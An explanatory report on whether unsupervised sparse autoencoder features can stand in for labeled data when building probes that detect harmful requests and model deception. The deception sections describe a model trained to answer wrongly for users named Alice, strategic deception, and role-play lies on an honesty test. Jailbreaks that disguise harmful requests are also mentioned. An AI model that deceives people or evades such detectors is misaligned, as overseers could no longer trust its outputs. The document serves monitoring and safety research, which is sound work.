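# Unsupervised dictionary features as a substitute for labeled probe training data

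## Probes, dictionary features and the labels they need

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce its output. These numbers often carry information that the output does not. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses them to detect a concept, for example that a user wants help with something harmful. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the numbers anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a language model doing the same job, which cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. But a probe has to be trained on examples labeled for the concept, and labels for harmful intent or deception take effort to get and are easy to dispute.

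Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would remove the need for labeled data. An SAE is a network that learns a large dictionary of recurring patterns, called features, from a model's internal activations without labeled examples. If a feature already tracked harmful intent, an engineer could find it and use it in place of a probe. But most published detectors built on SAE features used as many labeled training examples as the probes they were compared with, so judging whether SAEs reduce the need for labels requires checking how many each detector used.

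### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, usually a few thousand numbers long, called the token's activation at that layer. To train a probe, a researcher uses the activations from a single layer, often one near the middle of the model.

A label is a mark on an example that records whether the concept is present. A person can give it, or another model, or it can follow from the way somebody built the example. To train a probe, the researcher runs the model on a set of labeled texts, saves the activation $x$ of each, and looks for a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

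$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

comes out near 1 on the positive examples and near 0 on the negative ones. Logistic regression, the usual method, chooses the $w$ and $b$ that minimize the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. A confident wrong answer adds far more to this sum than a hesitant one. Once training ends, the probe flags any text whose $p$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

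*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares logistic regression with the difference of means, a simpler method that needs no iterative fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples, subtracts the average of the negative ones, and scores a new text by projecting its activations onto the resulting direction.

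Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The class averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, 1). Along this direction, the harmful prompts score 9 and 7 and the harmless ones 4 and 2, so a threshold of 5.5 separates them. A new prompt with activation (3, 0) scores 6, so the probe flags it. If the second harmful prompt is mislabeled as harmless, the direction changes to about (2.7, −0.7), and a larger second number now lowers the score instead of raising it. Without any labels, we can't compute the class averages, so we can't find the direction this way.

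### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

Many of the comparisons in later sections use the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained on Google's open Gemma 2 models. Each SAE processes one activation $x$ at a time, in three steps.

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds a constant vector. This turns $n$ numbers into $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. A sparsifying function $\phi$ then sets most of the $M$ numbers to zero:

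$$f(x) = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK SAEs keep only the $K$ largest entries. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU, which zeroes every entry below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each one. Finally the decoder rebuilds the activation from whatever survived:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

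Each $d_i$ is a direction in activation space. From here on, a feature is one entry of this dictionary, consisting of a direction $d_i$ and its strength $f_i(x)$ on a given token. Many papers use the term "latent" instead. Lieberum and colleagues use it to distinguish the learned entry from any concept the language model may actually represent, a distinction that still matters when using the looser term "feature".

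Training adjusts the two matrices, the constants and the thresholds to make this loss small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 .$$

The first term measures the SAE's error in reconstructing the activation. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each one is penalized. Older SAEs penalized the sum of the feature strengths instead of the count. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this older version, a high $\lambda$ leaves few features active but loses information, while a low $\lambda$ reconstructs the activation faithfully but uses so many features that people struggle to interpret them.

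A toy example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose the activation is (2, 2) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The SAE can rebuild the activation equally well from the first two directions at strength 2 each or from the third alone at strength 2.8. The loss is lower with the third because it uses one feature instead of two. If such activations are common in the training text, giving them their own direction reduces the overall loss.

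The loss contains only the activation, the SAE's copy of it and a count of active features, so training requires no labels. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and released more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in all. Google DeepMind (2025) released the successor set, *Gemma Scope 2*, on December 19. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also tuned SAEs in this set on conversations, taking users' prompts from public collections and having the Gemma 3 models write the replies. Nobody labeled the prompts as harmful or the replies as dishonest. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to about a million features, with a training target of 10 to 150 active features on an average token.

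A dictionary trained without labels may not include the concept an engineer cares about. No term in the loss refers to that concept, and what the dictionary learns depends on what recurs in the training text and helps reconstruct activations. The next section discusses reasons to expect useful concepts in it anyway.

An SAE produces one list of feature strengths per token, but a detector needs one list per text. Some researchers use the last token's list. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues also tried max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest strength across all tokens. A feature that is active on only one word in the middle of a long prompt therefore still counts. Max-pooling also gives the classifier roughly a hundred times as many active features per prompt, which they suspect makes overfitting easier.

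### How a feature gets a description

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered, unnamed directions. Nobody can go through a million of them by hand, so researchers have a language model write a short text for each, here called its automatic description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

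They first run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens, highlight the tokens on which the feature is active, list the activation strengths, and ask Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, what the snippets have in common. For a feature that was active in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", the resulting description was words for directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. To score a description, they give it to a language model along with a mixture of new snippets, and the model has to pick out those on which the feature is active. A description scores badly if it does not help the model do this. Describing a million features this way costs about 200 US dollars.

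This step doesn't need concept labels either, because the snippets are sorted by how strongly they activate the feature. But the description depends on which snippets are chosen. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples often gives a crisp phrase that misses much of what activates the feature, while an even spread across all strengths can give a phrase too vague to use. Snippets of 32 tokens are also too short to show patterns that span a longer passage. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the sample, so they couldn't be described. A later section covers how far an engineer can trust a description when choosing a detector.

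### Measuring a detector

Most of the results below are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the toy example above, the harmful prompts scored 9 and 7 and the harmless ones 4 and 2. The harmful prompt has the higher score in all four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 1.0. If the second harmful prompt had scored 3, it would have been below the harmless prompt that scored 4. Only three of the four pairs would then be in the right order, and the AUROC would be 0.75.

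AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so Bajwa and Poesio use it to compare methods whose raw scores lie on different scales. Deploying a detector also requires a threshold, which AUROC does not provide. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs using another set of labeled examples, giving false alarms the most weight.

A good AUROC on familiar data can also mislead, because a detector may do worse under distribution shift, when later examples differ in kind from those it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and found that existing kinds did poorly on long ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested them on French.

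A common cause of failure under distribution shift is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the concept. To avoid one, Bajwa and Poesio gave their deception probe only the tokens of the reply. Their training examples open with an instruction to be either an honest or a deceptive assistant, so a probe with access to those words could sort the examples perfectly without learning anything about deception.

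### Choosing features with labels

A description is one way to find a feature. The more common way is to compare feature strengths across labeled examples. For feature $i$, let $m_i^{+}$ be its average strength over the positive examples and $m_i^{-}$ its average over the negative ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compute for every feature

$$\Delta_i = \lvert m_i^{+} - m_i^{-} \rvert$$

and keep the $k$ features with the largest $\Delta_i$. A feature that averages 5.0 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones gets 4.5. Another that averages 6.0 and 5.8 gets 0.2, and the rule drops it in spite of its strength, since it is active on everything.

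This mean-difference rule needs labels because we can't compute either average without them, just as we couldn't compute a direction in the toy example. The next step is usually to fit a logistic regression on the strengths of the $k$ chosen features, using the same labels again. Any classifier that learns from labeled feature strengths instead of raw activations is a feature probe, and one restricted to $k$ features is a $k$-sparse probe. With $k = 1$, the probe consists of a single feature and a threshold.

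In their standard setting, Kantamneni and colleagues trained these feature probes on up to 1,024 labeled examples per task, as many as they used for ordinary probes. Even to find the single best feature for a task, they trained a probe on each of the top 128 features separately and kept the best one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 4,046 labeled prompts to train detectors of harmful intent, including probes that used 2 to 50 features. Bricken and colleagues also used labeled prompts, but they trained on all the features at once instead of selecting some, with a penalty that favors small weights. In all three cases, the detector needed labels even though the dictionary it was built on did not.

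### Why harmful intent and deception are hard to label

Some concepts are easy to label. For example, a program can mark every sentence that contains "living room". Harmful intent is harder to label because it is a fact about the writer that the prompt may not reveal. An attacker and a defender can write the same sentence, and Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with a cyberattack look very much like the ordinary, valuable requests of people who defend computer systems.

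The wording of a request does not determine whether it should be labeled "harmful". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text or repeating it in capitals. Every harmful word is still there, but the right label is now "harmless". They also added jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse) that make harmful requests look innocent. The right label for these is still "harmful", whether or not the model complies.

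Raters also disagree, even about grammar, which has textbook rules. In one check of CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, native English speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues later had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from the label for 25% of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues think harmful intent may simply be a fuzzy concept that depends on the values of whoever labels the examples or writes the labelers' rules.

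Deception poses a different problem because the label depends on the speaker's state. A model that gives a wrong date is lying only if it "believes" a different date; otherwise it is mistaken. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict the model's behavior. They are most concerned with strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They identify three ways that labels for strategic deception can be wrong.

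A model that appears to lie may be acting on a learned reflex, without trying to make anyone believe something false. For example, researchers have trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, and that model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Telling a reflex from a strategy requires changing the situation and checking whether the behavior changes with it, so each label requires a small investigation.

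A false statement may also be role-play. In a prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were safe and added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. Under MASK's rules, this answer is dishonest, but the model may have been acting a part rather than trying to deceive anyone. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked the same model what job the person who wrote such a prompt most likely had, AI safety researcher was among the most common answers.

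Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Gemini maintained under most questioning that it was Qwen, a rival model, when its instructions stated that it was. It did not maintain this identity in the same way when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. If the first instruction changes which model Gemini believes it is, then "I am Qwen" is false but honest, and a dataset that labels it a lie is wrong.

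Researchers usually avoid these problems by building the label into the example. Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true facts, cut the last five words from each, and placed every fragment in two conversations, one with an assistant told to be honest and one with an assistant told to deceive. The probe gets the same words in both, and only the instruction determines the label. This method takes little effort and avoids disagreement between raters. But the label records only the instruction, and a model told to deceive may be playing a role without any intent to deceive. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning have a different problem, since any deception that the model does not spell out gets labeled as honest.

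### A ladder of label use

Detectors that use dictionary features differ widely in how much of this labeling they need. The table orders them by how much of the detector depends on labels, with the ordinary probe at the top for comparison. Later sections refer to the rows by number.

| Rung | Detector | What the labels decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A feature chosen by its description | Nothing in the detector |
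| 1 | A feature chosen with a few labels | Which feature to use, and perhaps its threshold |
| 2 | A *k*-sparse probe | Which *k* features to use, and their weights |
| 3 | A probe on all features | A weight for every feature in the dictionary |
| 4 | An ordinary linear probe | A weight for every number in the activation |

Only rung 0 bears directly on the claim that labels are unnecessary. Even the threshold can be set without them, because a feature has strength zero on most tokens and "active at all" is a natural cut-off. Testing still requires labels, because someone who picks a feature by its description and has no labeled examples does not know how often the detector errs. For deception, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda regard trustworthy test examples as the main bottleneck for any detector.

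Rung 1 bears on a weaker and perhaps more useful claim, that a dictionary cuts the number of labels needed from thousands to a handful. Because this claim is about the number of labels, a single feature selected using 1,000 labeled examples belongs on rung 2 with $k = 1$, however simple it looks once found.

Detectors on rungs 2 and 3 normally train on the same labeled examples as the ordinary probe on rung 4. If they beat the probe, they have made better use of those labels but haven't reduced the number used. They are evidence that fewer labels are needed only when they match the probe after training on fewer labels.

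## Why a dictionary might save labels, and what synthetic data show

Rung 1 might save labels by reducing the number of directions to choose from. Training an ordinary probe means using labels to choose one direction from infinitely many. An SAE provides a finite list, so if one of its directions already matches the concept, labels are needed only to identify it.

### Counting the labels

Treat each of the $W$ features in a dictionary as a ready-made detector that flags a text whenever the feature is active, and suppose that at least one of them never errs. An engineer labels $m$ randomly drawn texts and discards every feature that gets any of them wrong. A feature that errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all texts gets a random text right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it survives all $m$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon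 m}$. There are at most $W$ such features, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $W e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{\ln W + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 131,072 features, an error of at most 5% and 95% confidence, this is (11.78 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 296 labeled examples. The size of the dictionary has little effect on this number, since each doubling adds only 14 examples. Trying 100 thresholds per feature makes the list 100 times longer but raises the number only to 388.

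An unregularized linear probe has no such list. Gemma 2 9B, for example, has activations of 3,584 numbers, so a probe on them has 3,585 parameters, including the constant. Unless the examples are affinely dependent, the probe can fit any 3,585 of them perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on 296 training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe will work on new texts. By this count, the dictionary reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of twelve.

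Most of that saving depends on a matching feature existing. If the best feature errs on 10% of texts, every feature soon gets an example wrong, and the engineer has to keep the one with the fewest errors. Telling a 10% error rate from a 15% one takes many more examples than ruling out a feature after a single mistake. The standard bound for this case, $\ln(2W/\delta)/(2(\varepsilon/2)^2)$, requires about 12,400 examples to guarantee a feature whose error rate is within 5 percentage points of the best. Both 296 and 12,400 are upper limits, and fewer labels may be enough in practice. However many labels the engineer uses, the chosen feature can't be better than the best one in the dictionary.

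The parameter count also makes the ordinary probe look worse than it is, because researchers almost always regularize it by penalizing large weights. A penalized probe can't fit arbitrary labels so easily, and the number of examples it needs depends more on how far apart the two classes lie than on the number of parameters. The perceptron, a linear classifier that corrects its weights after every mistake, is a classic example. If the longest activation has length $R$ and some boundary separates the two classes with every example at least $\gamma$ away from it, the perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes. With $R = 10\gamma$, that is at most 100 mistakes, whether each activation has three numbers or 3,584.

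The number of examples a probe needs also depends on the kind of penalty. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) reports that for logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (L1), this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. With a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (L2), it grows at least linearly in the worst case. The L1 result favors dictionaries, since a feature probe with this penalty needs few extra examples to handle the thousands of features unrelated to the concept. The L2 result limits ordinary probes only in the worst case, which a wide gap between the classes avoids. Kantamneni and colleagues never gave an ordinary probe more than 1,024 examples, and these probes were still hard to beat across their 113 datasets.

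### What an encoder loses and what it adds

The simplest objection to the dictionary is that it adds no information. The encoder computes the feature strengths from the activation alone, so they can't contain any information about a concept that the activation lacks. They may contain less, because the SAE never reconstructs the activation perfectly and may lose information about the concept.

A feature probe can learn some distinctions that a linear probe can't, because a linear probe can't use all the information in an activation and the encoder's sparsifying function is not linear. Suppose the activation is a single number $x$, and the dictionary has one feature that is active when $x$ is above 1 and another that is active when $x$ is below −1. A feature probe can flag both extremes by adding the two strengths, whereas a linear probe on $x$ has only one cut-off and can flag only one of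 them.

A single feature of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on a token when $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ exceeds a threshold, so a one-feature detector is a linear probe whose weights were learned from unlabeled text. With unlimited labels, a search over all linear probes would do at least as well on texts of the same kind as the labeled ones. The feature can therefore have an advantage only when labels are few or when the detector is used on different kinds of text.

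*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that nonlinear decoding may even be necessary. The argument starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap. If only $k$ of $n$ concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from about $k \ln(n/k)$ dimensions, while a linear one needs about $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(n/k)$. With 100 of a million concepts active, the nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and the linear one about 20,000, while a typical model has around 4,096. These formulas omit constant factors and concern recovering every concept at once, so a linear probe for one concept may still do well.

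Sparse coding is a nonlinear method that searches, separately for each activation, for a small set of directions that can reconstruct it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this search with one pass through its encoder. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) likens a ReLU encoder to a learned version of the search that stops before any refinement.

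Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested these methods on artificial activations with known concepts. They trained on some combinations of concepts and tested on others. For example, concept 1 appeared only with concept 2 in training and with concept 3 in the test. Every method still needed labels, because they trained the same kind of labeled classifier on each method's output. Sparse coding with the true dictionary had an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With a learned dictionary, sparse coding scored 0.92 against the linear probe's 0.83 for up to 500 concepts, but scored lower than the probe when there were more. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

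The SAE's errors came mainly from its dictionary, in which many directions were wrong. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept those directions but replaced the encoder with the full search, recovery barely improved. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a similar result for pretrained dictionaries, where extra search steps improved reconstruction but hardly changed probe scores.

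On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the differences are small. Averaged over eight text classification datasets, classifiers on sparse codes from a learned dictionary were 95.8% accurate, compared with 95.6% for linear probes on raw activations and 94.6% for classifiers on SAE features. The test texts were of the same kind as the training texts, so this comparison can't show whether the advantage on new combinations carries over to real activations.

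### Missing, split and absorbed concepts

The counting argument works only if some feature matches the concept, and there are several reasons to doubt that SAE training will produce one. The first term of the training loss is a squared error, so directions along which activations vary a lot dominate it. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another. Losing the second direction completely adds no more to this error than leaving 1% of the variance along the first unexplained. If the concept lies along the second direction, training only weakly favors keeping it.

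Rare concepts have a similar problem, because they contribute to the loss on few tokens. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were far more common than others, as they are in language models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the difference did not show in the reconstruction score. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent ones. This suggests that SAEs may miss a concept like a request for help with a cyberattack, which is rare in ordinary text.

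This test was harsh because Korznikov and colleagues allowed only 100 dimensions. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery broke down below roughly $2k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions, which is about 200 for the values of $n$ and $k$ in this test. But too few dimensions can't fully explain the poor recovery. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them in the same 100 dimensions, while the other three designs recovered almost none.

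A dictionary may also split a concept across several features. It might have separate features for weapons, malware, fraud and other harmful requests, each of which reconstructs its own kind of text more accurately than a single feature for all harmful requests would. An engineer who picks only one of them misses the rest. If the concept is split over five features and the detector flags a text when any of them is active, the engineer has to use the labels to identify a set of five. There are about $W^5/120$ such sets, and replacing $W$ with that number in the first bound raises the requirement from 296 examples to about 1,140. Splitting may be one reason why Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found no single feature that worked for harmful intent.

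Absorption is harder to notice. Bussmann, one of the developers of the Matryoshka SAEs discussed below, gives the example of a feature for words that start with E and another for "elephant". Both should be active on the word "elephant". But the sparsity penalty increases with each active feature, so the SAE achieves a lower loss if the "elephant" feature's direction includes a bit of "starts with E" and the general feature stays off. The general feature is then active on "eagle" and "engine" but not on "elephant". In the same way, a feature for dangerous chemistry could be active on most requests about it but inactive on those about nerve agents, because a nerve agent feature has absorbed them. The engineer would not discover this without labeled examples of requests about nerve agents.

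### A benchmark with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so when a detector performs poorly, it is hard to tell whether the SAE is at fault or the model doesn't represent concepts as directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes the second possibility by generating activations from known directions. Its standard dataset, released in February 2026, has 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. To make each activation, a program chooses which features are active (about 34 at a time), gives each a random strength, and adds up their directions scaled by those strengths.

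Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added the complications they expected to cause problems for SAEs on real models. A few features are active often and most are rare. Some tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features form hierarchies, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and this can lead to absorption. The SAEs have only 4,096 entries, a quarter of the number of true features, because the researchers expect SAEs to be too small for real models as well.

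For each feature in an SAE, they found the true feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the SAE feature detected it, counting any strength above zero as a detection. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

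The best SAE design averaged an F1 of about 0.88. A detector would get that score if it found 88 of 100 true cases and raised 12 false alarms, giving it a precision and recall of 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations to detect the 4,096 most frequent features averaged an F1 of 0.974 and an AUROC of 0.9999. AUROC can stay near 1 when F1 does not, because when negatives far outnumber positives, even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms relative to the number of positives.

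Since the features were directions here, the shortfall must come from the SAEs, their size and how they learn. The probes had 2 million activations labeled with the true state of every feature, four fifths of them for training, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned each probe's threshold to maximize F1. The SAE features were trained without labels and had no tuned threshold, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the known directions to choose which true feature each one should detect. Given that difference, an F1 of 0.88 without fitting anything to labels is respectable. The comparison doesn't show how many labels a probe needs to reach 0.88, and the claim on rung 1 depends on that number.

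The average also covers only the features the SAE has, so a true feature that matches none of them doesn't lower it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained probes on SAE features from the same artificial data. Each probe used 16 features and was trained on up to 1,024 labeled activations, half of them positive. For true features among the 4,096 most frequent, which he assumed the SAEs had learned, accuracy exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE. This was true even when the SAE's directions matched the true ones rather poorly, with average similarities between 0.56 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So a dictionary can hold enough information to detect a concept without having a clean feature for it, but a probe then needs labels to learn how to combine the features.

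The same kind of probe does much worse on a real model. Chanin measured an average accuracy of 76% with one feature and 80% with five for one of the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, across a large collection of text datasets. These probes had fewer features than the 16 in the artificial test, but the gap also reflects what artificial data leave out. Real concepts, such as the profession of a biography's subject, may not correspond to any one direction in the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, their correlations and their hierarchies, and that real models may have structure that nobody has thought to include. Their data can show that an SAE fails under favorable conditions, but not that harmful intent is a feature or that a detector for it would work on a new kind of prompt.

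### Massive activations and classification

On a few tokens, a few of the numbers in a language model's activation are enormous, which also affects what SAEs learn. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's activations along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well can score very well on total variance explained, even if it reconstructs the other directions poorly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the paper's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

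Selecting features by the SAE's own statistics can mislead. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. They trained several SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points, and on average 47 of one SAE's top 50 features had no counterpart in another. Many of these features were pieces of the dominant direction, which each SAE had split differently. A large effect on the model is therefore a poor reason for an engineer without labels to trust a feature.

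The effect on classification was small. Delisle and Tan trained $k$-sparse and ordinary probes on four standard text datasets covering sentiment, news topics and emotions, with up to 2,000 labeled examples per class. The table gives average accuracy in percent for four of their eight models.

| Model | 20 random features | 1 chosen feature | 20 chosen features | 100 chosen features | Full activation |
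|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47.8 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5 | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.7 | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1 | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE changed the 20-feature results by less than one point on average for every model. Removing it from the full activation changed the ordinary probe's accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The direction is mostly unrelated to these concepts, so a classifier trained with labels learns to ignore it.

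The gap between features and full activations is larger. Across all eight models, 20 features were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the full activation, and 100 features were 1 to 4 points less accurate. The single-feature results, which are the worst, exaggerate the problem because two of the datasets have more than two classes, and one feature can hardly tell six emotions apart. The SAEs were also small, with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and they were trained on 5 million tokens, compared with billions for *Gemma Scope*. Larger dictionaries might do better. Every detector in the table used thousands of labels.

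When probes use a few features selected with labels, much of their accuracy may come from the labels rather than the dictionary. Chanin built an SAE with random weights and adjusted it to have as many active features as a trained one. Probes on its five best features, selected with labels, averaged 74% accuracy on three datasets, compared with 86% for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues fixed some parts of their SAEs at random values, and these SAEs scored 0.69 on a similar test, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Among thousands of random directions, a few will correlate with almost any given concept, and selecting features with labels picks those out. Good accuracy with a few selected features is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept in training.

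### Whether newer designs help

The best design in *SynthSAEBench* was the Matryoshka SAE. Its training pushes the first 128 features to rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own, and does the same for the first 512, the first 2,048, and all 4,096. Bussmann explains that this pressure counters absorption. If a later "elephant" feature took over part of what an early "starts with E" feature represents, the early features alone would rebuild the activation for "elephant" badly, and the loss would go up. He reports that Matryoshka SAEs also had much less absorption in a first-letter test on Gemma 2 2B. But Matryoshka was also one of the three designs that recovered only 7% to 9% of the features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, and reducing absorption doesn't recover concepts that the dictionary never learned.

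Better reconstruction does not reliably lead to better detection either. Matching pursuit SAEs choose their active features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. They had the best reconstruction in *SynthSAEBench* but detected the true features poorly, apparently because they used accidental overlap between directions to lower the reconstruction error.

SAEs soon caught up with the probes on the artificial data. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a March 2026 post by one of the benchmark's creators, describes how Anthropic's model Claude proposed and tested new SAE designs in a loop. Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, which matches the probes. One of the changes, based on an idea Claude found in a 2010 paper, was an encoder that refines its answer over a few steps. Bussmann used a different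 method to reach 0.989, which is higher than the linear probes' score. The method checks whether removing each active feature would make the reconstruction worse and switches off those that don't help, about a third of them. None of the features' weights came from labels. This result is a practical counterexample to the claim that features can do only what a linear probe does.

These results did depend on labels, though, because Claude kept the designs that raised F1, and computing F1 requires knowing when each true feature is active. That information isn't available for a language model. The post's author suspects that some of the gain is specific to this one dataset and had not confirmed it on real models. On those models, the multi-step encoder seemed to break at its original setting, and at gentler settings any improvement was hard to tell from noise.

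Noise generally makes SAE designs hard to compare. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, three times each from different random starting points, and scored them with 34 measures. Only seven measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including a probing test with a single feature, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. Even on the most reliable probing test, two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by about 0.8 percentage points for the difference to be meaningful, and that threshold accounts only for randomness in the test, not in the training of the SAEs. Properly evaluating one design change on a language model can cost more than $1,000 in computing, according to the March post.

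## Detectors chosen from a feature's description, without labels

On a real language model, an engineer without labels can choose a feature only by its automatic description. The strongest version of the claim that dictionaries can replace labels is that these descriptions are enough. At rung 0 of the ladder, the engineer searches the descriptions for the concept, picks the matching feature, sets a threshold and starts flagging texts.

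### The procedure and where it can fail

Suppose the engineer wants to flag requests for help writing malware. The search can miss a suitable feature if its description is wrong or missing. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 65,536 features from the company Goodfire but found descriptions for only 61,521. They note that this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features, the kind this engineer needs.

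The search may also return several candidates, such as features for virus names, exploit code and security news, and their descriptions don't show which is the best detector. Description scores are little help, because they measure how well a description predicts the feature's activity, not how well the feature detects the concept. A feature for virus names could have a perfect description and still flag a history of computing while missing a request that describes an attack in plain words.

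With max-pooling, the natural threshold, which counts any activation as a detection, works less well on longer texts. If a feature is wrongly active on one token in 10,000, and these errors are independent, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, and one of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance.

Unlabeled text can partly solve this problem. The engineer can run the detector on ordinary prompts and raise the threshold until it flags only 1% of them. Even if every flag is wrong, the false alarm rate is only about 1%. But the engineer still doesn't know how many malware requests the detector misses. And at that threshold, if one prompt in 1,000 is a real malware request, at most one flag in ten is correct.

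Finally, the feature may be active on only part of what its description covers, for example because of absorption.

### AxBench

Few studies have tested this procedure directly. The clearest test is the concept-detection part of *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). They took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features with automatically generated descriptions, most written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini. They sampled 500 descriptions for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and treated each description as a concept to detect.

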